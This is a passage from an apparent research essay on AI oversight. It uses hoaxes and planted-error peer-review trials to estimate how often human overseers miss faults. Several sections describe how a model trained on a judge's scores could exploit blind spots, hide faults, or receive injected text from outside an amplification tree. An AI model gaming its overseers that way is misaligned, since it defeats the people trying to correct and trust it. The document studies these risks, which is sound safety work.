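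That second answer finds the largest error rate that the system can tolerate while staying useful. The true error rate may be higher, so the answer gives developers a workable setting but not a safe one. Irving admitted that the option wasn't wonderful, though he thought that other safety settings that reduce performance might have to be chosen the same way.

Bob's rule may also exclude every interesting argument. Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given computer program eventually stops, and the debate is about one particular program. Only a tiny fraction of all possible programs have any bearing on this one, so Bob could change every relevant answer and stay within his allowance. If hard questions about AI safety are like that, with few relevant human judgements among a vast number of irrelevant ones, Alice might have nothing to use even when ε is very small.

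Experiments with planted errors fit into this scheme because the experimenters know the right answer. They can therefore estimate a rate of human error without solving Dai's problem, but only for the kinds of error they thought to plant.

### Whether anyone is searching

Much of the pessimism above assumes that something is looking for the overseer's weak points. In machine learning, adversarial examples are inputs, such as images with slight, deliberate changes, that cause a model to make absurd mistakes. They are almost impossible to eliminate, but they rarely turn up unless a powerful adversary is looking for them, so they may be a misleading guide to what would go wrong in HCH. In a tree made only of well-meaning copies of one person, the self-repairing patterns described earlier could be the greater worry, because they need no adversary.

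If that is right, the person answering at the nodes could, as a precaution, follow a rulebook that forbids open-ended searches over all possible texts or programs. They could also decline to answer questions that seem dangerous. People have produced few texts that turn their readers against their own goals, so a tree limited to human ways of thinking may seldom come across one. These precautions would make the system less capable and leave some questions unanswered.

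Dai objects that a rulebook governs only the people who follow it. An adversary outside the tree, perhaps with its own AI system, could search for a message that looks harmless but, when processed, leads the tree to generate the harmful question itself. The rulebook proposal assumed that no such outsider could get text into the tree, which isn't true of a tree that reads web pages, emails or submitted papers.

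When a judge's scores train a model, the training searches by design for outputs that the judge scores highly, whatever rules the judge follows and whether or not anyone intends harm. A referee faces something similar only when an author is prepared to revise and resubmit until a journal accepts the paper.

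## Hoaxes and stings: who was fooled, and under what conditions

Most hoaxers have not searched very hard for a persuasive text. The texts in four well-known cases range from sentences a program strung together at random to papers the hoaxers spent months revising on referees' advice. The readers varied just as much, and the most famous of the four hoaxes never went to a referee.

### Sokal's article

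In 1996 Alan Sokal, a physicist at New York University, published an article in the cultural studies journal *Social Text* proposing that quantum gravity is a social and linguistic construct. He had deliberately filled it with nonsense to find out whether the journal would print something that sounded good and flattered its editors' ideological preconceptions. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Sokal affair*, the journal did not practise academic peer review at the time, and the editors did not send the article to an outside physicist.

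The sociologist Lagerspetz (2020) concludes that the Sokal hoax shows nothing about peer review, though it does show something about the authority of a physics professor. The editors wanted a respected physicist in their issue on dialogue between disciplines. They asked Sokal for revisions, and when he refused, they printed the article anyway.

Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996) collects some of the arguments that followed. The editors said they had taken the piece as an "earnest attempt" by a scientist to find support in postmodern philosophy. Steven Fuller, a sociologist who had written for the same issue, noticed something odd but attributed it to a physics education that had left out the history of the subject. A reader who assumes honesty can explain away many such oddities.

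The literary scholar Stanley Fish argued that only someone with "a deep and corrosive attitude of suspicion" would have detected the hoax. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel disagreed. They wrote that referees have to trust experimental results because they generally can't verify them, but Sokal reported no experiment, and a referee could assess his arguments by reading the paper. One passage in it connects the "pro-choice" position on abortion with the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory about picking one member from each of many sets.

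Boghossian and Nagel seem right about that passage. A mathematician would have caught it without suspecting anyone. An editor who didn't know the axiom of choice couldn't have told the passage from real mathematics, however suspicious they were. The editors lacked sensitivity, and a warning would have helped mainly by prompting them to ask someone who knew. An overseer in an amplification tree can ask an assistant what the axiom says, so the hoax is weak evidence about overseers. Sokal later wrote that the hoax proved only that the editors of one rather marginal journal had neglected their duty.

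### SCIgen

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote SCIgen in 2005, partly to prove that conferences would accept meaningless papers. The program combines strings of words at random into fake computer-science papers, and anyone can download it. Scientific American's *Publishers Withdraw More than 120 Gibberish Science and Engineering Papers* reports that Cyril Labbé, a computer scientist in Grenoble, found its output in more than 30 conference proceedings from 2008 to 2013. Springer had published 16 of the papers and the engineering institute IEEE more than 100. One abstract described an effort to disprove that "spreadsheets can be made knowledge-based, empathic, and compact". The conference that accepted it had promised on its website that reviewers considered every manuscript's "merits and contents".

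Labbé said that the papers were "quite easy to spot", and it is hard to believe that anyone read them with even slight attention. Springer nevertheless confirmed that its proceedings had been peer reviewed. IEEE would not say whether its conferences were supposed to be. Even a referee who trusted the author completely should have noticed that the sentences made no sense.

*Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature* later found 243 SCIgen papers from 19 publishers and estimated their prevalence at about 75 per million papers in information and computing sciences. Publishers had retracted 12 of the 243 and silently removed another 34. Nobody knows how many SCIgen papers conferences rejected, so these counts give no acceptance rate.

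Some users had also edited the bibliographies to cite genuine papers, apparently to inflate the counts in a citation index. Nobody had tailored the rest of the text to any reader, human or automated.

### Bohannon's sting

The journalist John Bohannon ran a much more systematic test in 2013, described in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?* He sent a fake paper to 304 open-access journals (free for anyone to read) that charge authors a publication fee, each from a different publisher. Of these publishers, 167 were only in the Directory of Open Access Journals, a list of supposedly credible titles, 121 were only on a librarian's list of suspected "predatory" publishers, and 16 were on both.

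The paper claimed that a molecule from a lichen slows the growth of cancer cells. A program varied the molecule, the lichen and the type of cell but left the rest of the science the same. According to one caption, the effect depended on the dose, but the graph showed the same modest effect at every dose. The molecule was dissolved in alcohol, which kills cells, and the control cells got no alcohol. A second experiment was supposed to show that the molecule makes cells more sensitive to radiation, but its control cells received no radiation. A referee could find all of these flaws in the manuscript, without the raw data.

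Bohannon wanted a competent referee to catch the faults. Two groups of molecular biologists at Harvard read his drafts, and when the early data looked strange enough to be interesting, he replaced them with duller mistakes. He took more trouble to disguise the author, inventing African scientists and institutions and hoping that editors would not be suspicious when they found no trace of them online. He also ran the text through Google Translate into French and back so that it would not read like a native speaker's English.

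By the time the article went to press, 157 journals had accepted the paper and 98 had rejected it. Another 29 seemed to be abandoned, and 20 were still considering it. About 60% of the 255 decisions showed no sign of peer review. Of the 106 journals that visibly reviewed the paper, 70% accepted it, and most of the reviews dealt only with layout, formatting and language. Only 36 of the 304 submissions received comments pointing out any of the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those 36 anyway.

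These figures allow a rough breakdown of the decisions, if all 36 were among the 255 that journals had finished with.

| What happened before the decision | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No sign of peer review | about 83 | about 66 |
| Review that missed the scientific faults | about 58 | about 12 |
| Review that recognised at least one fault | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 157 | 98 |

More than half of the acceptances showed no sign of a referee, and in another tenth the editor accepted the paper despite the faults a referee had found. That leaves about 58 acceptances, or 37%, in which a referee may have read the paper and missed the faults. This figure is probably too high, because some of the "reviews" may have been clerical checks. The *Journal of Natural Pharmaceuticals* asked for different reference formats and a longer abstract, then accepted the paper after 51 days. Its editor-in-chief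 admitted to having let staff run the journal for two years.

The headline acceptance rate of 62% is therefore a poor measure of what an attentive reader misses. Some journals did read the paper attentively. *PLOS ONE* asked about the ethics of the experiment before sending it out for review, and rejected the paper two weeks later on scientific grounds. Hawkes reports in *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals* that two Hindawi journals also rejected it.

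The strangest part of the result is that editors overruled 16 reviews, accepting 44% of the papers in which a referee had found a scientific fault. At the general medical journal described earlier, editors did not reject about one in nine of the papers that every referee wanted to reject. Money is an obvious possible explanation, since the journals Bohannon targeted earned their fee only if they published. A journal owned by Sage sent him an acceptance letter with an invoice for $3,100, although its editor said that later technical checks could still have stopped the paper. We can't tell from these figures whether the editors were greedy or inattentive.

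No editor can overrule an overseer whose scores train a model. But a developer eager to release a model could ignore even a more perceptive overseer's objections, much as these editors ignored their referees.

### The missing control group

Critics objected that Bohannon had sent nothing to subscription journals, which are paid by readers and libraries. Phil Davis, a publishing consultant, agreed in The Scholarly Kitchen that without that comparison, nobody could say open-access journals were worse. He still thought the sting worthwhile because it showed that many publishers promised peer review and did not provide it.

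In Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers*, Bohannon said he had considered including subscription journals, but that they often take months to decide and sometimes more than a year. In a later interview, The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), he argued that he hadn't needed them, because you don't have to test horses to find out how many zebras have a disease. He also pointed out that he had covered every fee-charging, English-language publisher with a suitable journal, rather than a sample. A commenter replied that testing the horses would still be useful, because if they were equally sick, the question would become what was wrong with horse-like animals in general.

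Bohannon answers the criticism well for the question he set out to study. But anyone who cites his figures as evidence about peer review in general is generalizing to journals unlike those he surveyed, and overseers are even less like them. His figures also give every publisher the same weight, regardless of how much it publishes. A commenter from Web of Science, a selective index of journals, reported in The Scholarly Kitchen that the index covered 3 of the 157 journals that accepted the paper and 36 of the 98 that rejected it. This means that only 8% of the indexed journals that reached a decision accepted the paper.

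Bohannon submitted no sound version of the paper, and that control matters more for the comparison with overseers. Without it, his results include no false alarm rate, and some of the 98 journals that rejected the paper might have rejected good work from unknown authors too.

### The "grievance studies" papers

In 2017 and 2018, James Lindsay, Helen Pluckrose and Peter Boghossian wrote 20 fake papers for journals in gender studies and neighbouring fields, which they called "grievance studies" because they thought those fields put political grievances ahead of truth. They published their own account, *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship*, in Areo in 2018. When they stopped, journals had accepted seven of the papers, four of which were already online. Another seven were still undecided, and the hoaxers had given up on the remaining six.

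The hoaxers expected highly regarded journals to publish obvious hoaxes, but their first attempts failed, and within a few months they decided they had been wrong. They then read the literature more closely, sought referees' comments and complied with them, and emphasized whatever the comments suggested would help. None of their papers reached peer review at first, but by their count 94.4% did later.

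Lagerspetz counted 19 manuscripts, 28 submissions and 21 final decisions in the correspondence that the hoaxers posted online. Eleven manuscripts reached referees, who wrote 37 reports averaging 1,037 words and recommended 97 pieces of further reading. Seven of the 21 decisions were acceptances, six after peer review and one, for a rambling piece of poetry and reflection, without it. Lindsay once tweeted that there had been 48 submissions, and if so, only about 15% succeeded. The journals that accepted papers had an average impact factor (a measure of how often other articles cite them) of 0.89, compared with 1.58 for those that refused.

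These referees did read the papers. One paper reported almost 1,000 hours spent watching dogs and their owners in the parks of Portland, Oregon. The referees asked for more detail about the methods, and the next version described the data collection more precisely, though nobody had collected any data. Such questions expose or improve weak work when the author is honest, but here the hoaxers learned from them what to invent next. Lagerspetz notes that referees have almost no way to recognise made-up results, and that papers with supposed data were the easiest to get accepted.

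Referees also contributed ideas. One suggested the term "transhysteria", which became a central concept of another paper. A referee of a manuscript that went through six reviews remarked that authors rarely took comments into account so conscientiously. In Lagerspetz's view, the project ended up testing how quickly three people from neighbouring disciplines could learn to write an acceptable paper with expert coaching. His fuller study, *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020), concludes that the line between a hoax and a serious paper gradually blurred.

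If so, it isn't clear how many of the seven acceptances were mistakes. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) finds the papers much tamer than the hoaxers later claimed. Lindsay and his colleagues told the press that the dog-park paper advocated training men like dogs, but the paper calls the training "purely metaphorical". They also said that they had rewritten part of Hitler's *Mein Kampf* in feminist language, but two plagiarism checkers found almost no overlap between the accepted version and any other text, and the ideas it shared with Hitler's book were mostly common in political manifestos. If papers like these had been sincere, referees could reasonably have approved them. Invented data, however, made a paper unsound no matter how sensible its argument was.

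Readers exposed the project after publication. In July 2018 a Twitter account that mocks poor scholarship drew attention to the dog-park paper. Journalists looked for its author and found no record of her or her institute, and the journal asked for proof of her identity. The journalists started from doubt and made a check that referees don't normally make; they hadn't judged the argument any better. An oversight scheme could include similar checks on where a text came from.

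### How far the texts were fitted to their readers

| Case | Fitting before submission | Use of readers' feedback |
|---|---|---|
| SCIgen | None, apart from some bibliographies | None |
| Bohannon | Plausible surface, with faults kept easy to find | Cosmetic changes only |
| Sokal | Written to flatter the editors | Refused their revisions |
| Grievance studies | Built on each field's literature | Revised repeatedly on referees' advice |

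An acceptance means something different in each row. Any attentive reader should reject a SCIgen paper, so when one is accepted, the likely cause is carelessness. Rejecting Bohannon's paper required a little more, namely some knowledge of experiments and a look at the first graph. The grievance papers got through referees who read closely and wrote long reports. These papers are the nearest human counterpart to a text optimized against its reader, because the hoaxers kept what worked and changed what referees objected to.

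*A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* estimates, partly from an interview with Pluckrose, that the three hoaxers together spent about 155 hours a week on the project. Over ten months, that comes to some 330 hours per paper, whereas a referee typically spends three to five hours on a review. The hoaxers received only 21 decisions, because a journal often takes three to six months to reach one. In the 2018 amplification experiments, the program that stood in for the human overseer was consulted at least 6,000 times for each puzzle. But the hoaxers got much more from each response, because a thousand words of advice contain far more information than a single score.

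The hoaxers' success rate rose from zero to about a third with this small amount of feedback. Better deception explains only part of the improvement. The papers also became less absurd, and a referee who asks for clearer methods or better sources is asking for real improvements. The faults that survived were those that referees couldn't see, above all the invented data. An overseer who scores a model will face the same ambiguity when approval rates rise during training.

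### What hoaxes can show about overseers

The dog-park paper shows that expert, careful referees can miss a hoax when the evidence that would expose it is not in the text. This also applies to a judge who reads only a model's own report of its experiments, but much less to one who can open the logs and rerun the code. The referees had no comparable way to check the dog observations.

We can't learn from hoaxes how often an attentive overseer would miss a fault, because hoaxers don't control who reads their texts, or whether anybody does. The SCIgen papers and most of Bohannon's acceptances therefore overstate the weakness of an overseer who is certain to read the input. But the hoax record understates the danger from a long search for faults that the overseer misses. Lindsay and his colleagues, working at a human pace, believed they could have kept exploiting a blind spot to place one or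 two papers a month indefinitely.

A hoax also cannot test a reader who has been warned about it, since the warning would give it away. Bohannon's sting put some editors on their guard afterwards. One commented under his interview in The Scholarly Kitchen that it had raised their "paranoia level a little bit" and that they now wondered which submission would be the next test. Another journal accepted the fake paper about a month after the sting became public. Neither anecdote shows whether the wary editor became better at catching bad papers or only harsher on good ones.

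## Controlled trials: how many planted errors referees find

In a planted-error trial, researchers put faults into a manuscript, send it to many referees, and count how many faults each report mentions. They can therefore tell whether the referees read the paper, which hoaxers seldom can. Most of the well-known trials took place at medical journals in the 1990s and early 2000s.

In an early trial, Magne Nylenna, Povl Riis and Yngve Karlsson (1994) sent two invented manuscripts with obvious methodological flaws to about 180 Scandinavian referees. Each referee got one manuscript in English and the other in a Scandinavian language. The trial was mainly about what influences referees, and one of the manuscripts got better marks in English than in the local language.

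Three later trials counted how many planted errors referees found. William Baxt and colleagues (1998) wrote a fictitious report claiming that intravenous propranolol relieves migraine, and sent it to the reviewers of *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Fiona Godlee and two colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a real paper that the BMJ, a general medical journal, had accepted. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) used three published papers and a larger group of BMJ referees.

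| Trial | Reports received | Errors planted | What referees knew | Major errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt | 203 | 10 major, 13 minor | Apparently nothing | About 34% |
| Godlee | 221 | 8 weaknesses | Four of the five groups knew they were in a study | About 25% |
| Schroter | 418 to 522 per paper | 9 major, 5 minor per paper | All knew the papers were part of a study | 29%, 30% and 33% |

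These averages are very similar, even though the manuscripts and errors were different. None of Godlee's referees mentioned more than five of the eight weaknesses, according to the Peer Review Congress abstract of the trial. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that covers these trials, reports that 16% found none. If every referee had an independent one-in-four chance of spotting each weakness, only 10% would have found none.

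Some referees are evidently much better at finding planted errors than others. *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on peer review, reports that the number of errors referees found in the first paper of the Schroter trial had a standard deviation of 1.9. It would have been at most 1.4 if all referees had been equally good and had spotted each error independently. A developer could use planted errors to choose the best readers as overseers, whereas editors usually have to take whoever is willing. But choosing well matters more for the developer, because every copy in the tree has the chosen person's weaknesses.

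### What the BMJ referees noticed

Schroter and colleagues approached 1,256 reviewers, and 609 agreed to take part. The test papers were reports of randomized trials comparing ways of organising clinical work, on subjects that a referee from any branch of medicine could follow, such as medical records. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles and inserted the errors. Referees had three weeks for each paper and were not paid. They knew the papers were part of a study, but apparently didn't know that the errors were deliberate. Some found the original article in a bibliographic search, and either assumed the paper must be good or realised that someone had tampered with it and looked harder.

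Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, analysed the reports of 607 referees in more detail. Out of nine major errors, referees found an average of 2.58 in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Those who left the trial after the first paper had found an average of 2.11 errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who stayed, so the later papers had more diligent readers. Two of the three groups had also received training by then. The slight rise therefore doesn't show that referees improve with practice.

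In all three papers, referees found biased randomization more often than any other error. Randomization is biased when something other than chance influences which treatment a participant gets. Over 60% of the referees who recommended rejection identified this error, compared with under 40% of those who didn't recommend it. Courses on clinical trials teach people to check for this early. The 2008 analysis warns editors that referees are particularly likely to miss errors about a study's context, which are harder to reduce to a rule.

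Missing information may be the hardest fault to notice. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Together, the reviewers caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. If human readers share this weakness, it matters a great deal in an amplification tree, where a node usually reads a short answer that leaves out nearly everything the assistant saw. The top node in the transit example cannot notice that the ridership forecast ignored a planned new suburb unless it thinks to ask.

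### Errors that referees saw but did not report

Counts of reported errors underestimate what referees notice. Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, wrote in a letter to *Times Higher Education* that she had unknowingly taken part in a BMJ experiment. The paper she reviewed had eight planted errors, so the experiment was almost certainly Godlee's. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper was unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered a fuller list, but they never asked for it. She suspects that many other referees would also "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" and get back to work.

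She would score three errors at most, even though she had understood that the paper was hopeless. Schroter and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their trial, and the time their referees spent is consistent with it. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, gives averages of 109 minutes for Schroter's untrained referees and 117 for the trained ones, well below the three to five hours that referees typically report. These referees may have stopped because they had seen enough, or they may have made less effort because the paper wasn't a real submission.

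Early stopping can't explain all the missed errors. Referees who recommended acceptance or found no faults hadn't already condemned the paper, so they had no such reason to stop looking. Among Baxt's referees, those who wanted to accept the paper found only 17% of the major errors, whereas those who wanted to reject it found 39%. If early stopping were the main reason for low counts, the referees who wanted to reject the paper should have found fewer errors than those who wanted to accept it.

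### What training changed

After the first paper, one of Schroter's groups attended a full-day workshop on what editors want and how to appraise a randomized trial. Another group received similar material to study at home, and a third group got no training. The referees received the second paper two to three months later and the third paper about six months after that.

| Group | Major errors found, paper 2 | Major errors found, paper 3 | Recommended rejection, paper 2 |
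|---|---|---|---|
| Self-taught | 3.14 | 3.37 | 92% |
| Workshop | 2.96 | 3.18 | 84% |
| No training | 2.13 | 2.71 | 76% |

On the second paper, trained referees found about one more major error out of nine than untrained ones. On the third paper the gap was between a half and two thirds of an error, and it was no longer statistically significant once Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the referees' baseline scores and for multiple comparisons. Editors rated the quality of the self-taught group's reports on the second paper 0.29 points higher than the untrained group's on a five-point scale, but the researchers had decided in advance that a difference under 0.4 was too small to matter to an editor.

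The effect on recommendations lasted longer. On the third paper, 91% of the self-taught group still recommended rejection, compared with 74% of the untrained group. Training may have made referees stricter more than it made them better at finding errors. We can't tell from this trial because, like Bohannon's sting, it included no sound paper.

Other attempts to train referees have not clearly worked either. The meta-analysis combined four trials, including this one, with 616 reviewers in total. It found no overall effect on the quality of reports, though the trials' results were inconsistent and the estimate was imprecise. One explanation suggested in Retraction Watch's *do peer reviewers get worse with experience* (2010) is that deliberate practice requires immediate feedback, which referees hardly ever get. A 2002 study found that simple written feedback didn't help them, but such feedback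 comes long after the work and doesn't list the errors the referee missed.

A designer could train an overseer very differently, by planting errors in its work every day and revealing within minutes any it missed. None of these trials tested such intensive training, so their disappointing results are weak evidence about whether it would work. Forgetting is also less of a problem if the overseer is a model that imitates a person. A model trained on someone's decisions in the week after a workshop would keep the benefit six months later, although it would also keep any excessive strictness.

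### Rejection without diagnosis

Baxt's trial found that referees can miss most of a paper's major errors and still rarely advise accepting it, which we couldn't learn from hoax stories. The referees missed about two thirds of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions. Of the 199 who made a recommendation, 15 advised acceptance, 67 revision and 117 rejection.

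A reader can reject a bad input without finding its main fault. At most 65 of the 203 referees had noticed the problem with the conclusions, so at least 52 of the 117 who rejected the paper must have missed it. They had other reasons for rejecting it, which were easy to find in a paper with ten major errors.

The 7% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because referees rarely recommend accepting any paper as it stands. At the general medicine journal described earlier, 7% of reports on ordinary submissions did so. A recommendation to reject is a better sign that a referee noticed something unusual. Among Baxt's referees, 59% recommended rejection, compared with 28% of the reports at that journal. These are different journals, and some of the ordinary papers were surely bad too. But if we treat the 28% as false alarms, d′ is about 0.8, so referees could tell this dreadful paper from an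 average one, though not very reliably.

A third of Baxt's referees wanted the paper revised. Asking for revisions can help an honest author, who may discover while revising that the conclusion doesn't hold, but it is a bad response to an author who only wants approval. The "grievance studies" hoaxers improved their acceptance rate by following this kind of advice.

The test papers also had an unusual number of faults. Schroter and colleagues say that BMJ reviewers would not usually be sent papers this poor. If a referee has a 29% chance of spotting each major error, independently of the others, the chance of spotting at least one is 95% in a paper with nine major errors, but 29% in a paper with only one. Training might remove a model's conspicuous mistakes and leave a single fatal one surrounded by good work. Refusing on general suspicion would then offer much less protection.

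### Whether an overseer can refuse

A judge whose scores train a model can reject an answer as easily as a referee can reject a paper. A low score needs no explanation, and it discourages a bad answer even when the judge dislikes it for the wrong reason. But the model may learn to remove what made the judge suspicious and keep the underlying fault. Similarly, a referee who rejects a paper for sloppy statistics, without noticing that its conclusion is unsupported, teaches the author to tidy up the statistics.

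Refusing is a bigger problem for a node that answers questions, because its parent needs an answer. The seven-level tree from the theory section has 1,093 nodes. If each node refused to proceed on 1% of sound inputs, and one refusal halted a run, the tree would be very safe but useless, because only about one run in 60,000 would finish.

Journals can reject many papers without doing much harm because authors can submit them elsewhere, but if a tree refuses to answer a question, there is usually no second tree with different standards to try.

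A node should probably treat its suspicion as a new question, either by asking another assistant to check the answer or by asking the first one for its evidence. If every objection led to one extra check that took as much work as the original answer, the warned reader in the theory section, who objected to 31% of sound texts, would add about a third to the work of handling them, which is manageable. The node still has to decide what to do if the check finds nothing and the suspicion remains. We should expect this to happen often, because in Baxt's trial many referees who rightly rejected the paper could not have told an assistant what its main fault was.

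### Readers who were not warned

Planted-error trials are only partly tests of unsuspecting readers, though they are often described that way. Godlee compared two groups that differed only in whether the referees knew they were in a study, and found no significant difference in how many weaknesses they mentioned. With about 44 reports per group, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Knowing that you are in a study is also a much weaker hint than being told that the paper contains eight planted errors.

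Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, gave readers a far more direct hint. They asked 260 people in seven countries to check the tables and figures of a published heart study for discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that can't both be true. There were 39, none of them planted. Readers found 4.7% of them on average, and 62% of readers found none. No one noticed that the figures implied a patient with a score of −24.8 on a heart failure scale with no negative values.

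Telling people to look for errors may still help, since most of these readers did not really follow the instruction. Half of them were medical students, and the median time among those who recorded it was 20 minutes. When Cole and colleagues asked what they had been doing, many said they had been comparing the two groups of patients or considering the conclusions. Only 30% described looking for discrepancies in both of the main tables. A developer who pays overseers and checks their work could presumably do better.

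*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two open models on 55 conference submissions containing 145 planted errors. The models detected 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the prompt included one sentence telling them to verify the paper. Such gains are relevant to amplification trees because much of a tree would consist of models, but these two still missed most of the errors with the added sentence.

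The lack of an explicit warning is therefore a reason to think the trials overstate how vulnerable overseers are. It is unclear by how much, because even the readers who got an instruction often failed to act on it.

### Errors that nobody selected

The researchers planted errors that a competent referee ought to find, and didn't test different versions to see which would slip through. This pushes the estimate the other way. Most recent planted-error tests use AI reviewers. One of them, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), graded its errors from subtle to blatant, and almost every system's average detection rate rose as the errors became more blatant. The best systems caught between 57% and 73% of the subtlest errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones. A trial's detection rate therefore depends partly on how subtle its designers made the errors.

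The discrepancies in the heart study had been through a kind of selection, since they had survived peer review, published criticism, a re-evaluation by the editors and a further statistical review. Cole's readers found a far smaller share of them than referees find of freshly planted errors. The readers' inexperience and haste must account for part of the gap, so we can't say how much of it is due to selection, but we would expect selection to lower the share found.

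An author can also make errors harder to notice without changing them. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals read one of two versions of the same report, which differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference between treatments. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version, gave the positive version higher marks for its methods, and were more likely to recommend publishing it. Nobody had optimized the paper, yet changing only its main finding made referees less critical of the rest of it. A model that learns which conclusions its overseer prefers could gain the same advantage without learning to hide mistakes.

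The detection rate of about one third is thus most informative about the start of training, when a model's errors are still ordinary and the overseer reads much as a referee does. None of these trials followed the same referees while an author learned which errors they missed.

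## Experiments that change one condition: pay, warning, base rate and directed checking

The referees who found about a third of the planted errors were volunteers, knew little about the test, and had a whole paper to judge. A developer could pay overseers, warn them, control how often they see a bad input, and tell them exactly what to check. Researchers have tested each of these changes on some kind of reader, but seldom on referees looking for planted errors.

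### Pay

*Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) reviews 52 published experiments inside working peer-review systems. Only two of them paid referees.

The economists Chetty, Saez and Sándor (2014) ran the larger experiment at the *Journal of Public Economics*. For about 20 months, they randomly assigned each of the 2,061 referees the journal invited to one of four offers. Boudreau gives these results for three of the offers.

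| Offer to the referee | Invitations accepted | Median time to report |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week deadline | 67.6% | 47.8 days |
| Four-week deadline | 64.1% | 35.5 days |
| Four-week deadline, $100 gift card for meeting it | 72.0% | 27.2 days |

The fourth group had six weeks to review and learned that the journal would post their review times online under their names. This made them slightly faster but less willing to accept review requests. Shortening the deadline saved twelve days at no cost, and the gift card saved another eight. None of these changes measurably affected what referees recommended or how editors rated their reports.

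Cotton, Alam and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Monetary Incentives on Peer Review Acceptance and Completion*, tested a larger payment at *Critical Care Medicine*. In alternating two-week blocks, the journal's invitations offered either $250 for a completed review or nothing. Referees accepted 52.7% of the 414 paid invitations and 47.8% of the 301 unpaid ones, a difference that could easily be chance. They completed reviews for 49.8% of paid invitations and 42.2% of unpaid ones, and the paid reviews arrived about a day sooner. Part of the gain in completed reviews came after acceptance, since 94% of those who accepted a paid invitation delivered a report, compared with 88% of those who accepted an unpaid one.

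The journal paid for all 206 reports in the paid blocks, but it would have received about 175 of them at the unpaid rate, so each additional report cost roughly $1,600. Editors rated 205 of the trial's 333 reports and saw no difference in quality between paid and unpaid reports. *Monetary Incentives for Peer Review at a Medical Journal*, a conference abstract of the trial, gives a median rating of 75 out of 100 for both groups.

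In a six-month pilot in 2024, *Biology Open* changed more than the fee. It recruited 80 referees in advance to handle 20 manuscripts, according to EASE's *A step towards feasible payments for reviewers?*. Some earned £220 per review, and others earned a retainer of £600 a quarter for up to three reviews. They had four working days for each report and took 4.13 days on average. The handling editor scored every report 0, 50 or 100, and the journal would not pay a referee who got 0. Every report got 100, so the scores can't show whether some referees read more carefully than others.

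Biology Open expanded its paid review scheme in 2025. According to Research Information's *Biology Open paid peer review model cuts times to five working days* (2026), a first decision took 5.5 working days on average, compared with 37.7 under ordinary review. Referees accepted 67% of the paid invitations and 23% of the unpaid ones. Editors gave fewer low scores to paid reports, and the journal accepted 59% of papers under the paid scheme and 61% under the old one. But the journal did not assign manuscripts to paid review at random. The pilot, described in *Fast & Fair peer review*, covered all the manuscripts of two of the journal's ten editors, and the later version covered the submissions that the paid referees had the expertise to judge.

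All three journals measured quality by asking editors to rate reports, but editors usually don't know which faults a report has missed. Ratings at *Annals of Emergency Medicine* still correlate at 0.53 with a referee's ability to find deliberate errors in a test manuscript, according to *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers*. That leaves about 70% of the variation in error-finding unexplained.

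Padding a review can also raise its rating. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) describes a randomized trial at the 2022 NeurIPS conference in which researchers lengthened reviews without adding information. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) reports that the longer versions got higher ratings. A paid referee who wrote more but noticed nothing extra could therefore look better to an editor.

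Planted errors would have given a more direct answer. Suppose every referee who reported to *Critical Care Medicine* during the trial had also read a test paper with nine major errors. If their scores had varied as much as those of the BMJ's referees, the trial would probably have detected any gain of 0.6 or more in the average number of errors found. The BMJ's training produced a gain of about 0.6 on its third paper.

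Paid overseers could plausibly read more carefully than volunteers, but these trials didn't test that. Referees in them earned money for speed, for completing a review or for satisfying the editor, but never for finding a fault. Pay may matter more for whom it attracts than for how carefully they read. Boudreau concludes that judgements depend heavily on who does the reviewing and hardly at all on incentives or procedures. If pay doubles the number of people who accept an invitation, a developer who selects overseers by testing them on planted errors has more candidates to choose from.

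### Warning

In the 52 experiments Boudreau lists, researchers never appear to have told referees that a paper might be fabricated. An editor could hardly say this about a real submission without insulting its author, but a researcher could say it about a test paper. The closest evidence comes from research on lies and fraudulent emails.

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, argues in his truth-default theory that people ordinarily believe one another without considering whether a statement is false, until something triggers suspicion. Critics, including the psychologist Chris Street, think people are making a reasonable guess, leaning towards belief when they have little else to go on because most statements are honest. If Levine is right, a warning could prompt people to evaluate statements they would otherwise have believed, and so raise sensitivity. If Street is right, a warning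 might mainly change the guess, which lowers the criterion.

*Phishing for the Truth* used both genuine emails and phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal from the reader, so its results can separate these effects. The 117 participants played the role of someone managing 50 emails, and the researchers told only half of them that the study was about recognising phishing. The warned participants handled the phishing emails significantly better and took longer over their decisions. They were also better at telling phishing from genuine emails, so they had not simply become readier to call an email fake.

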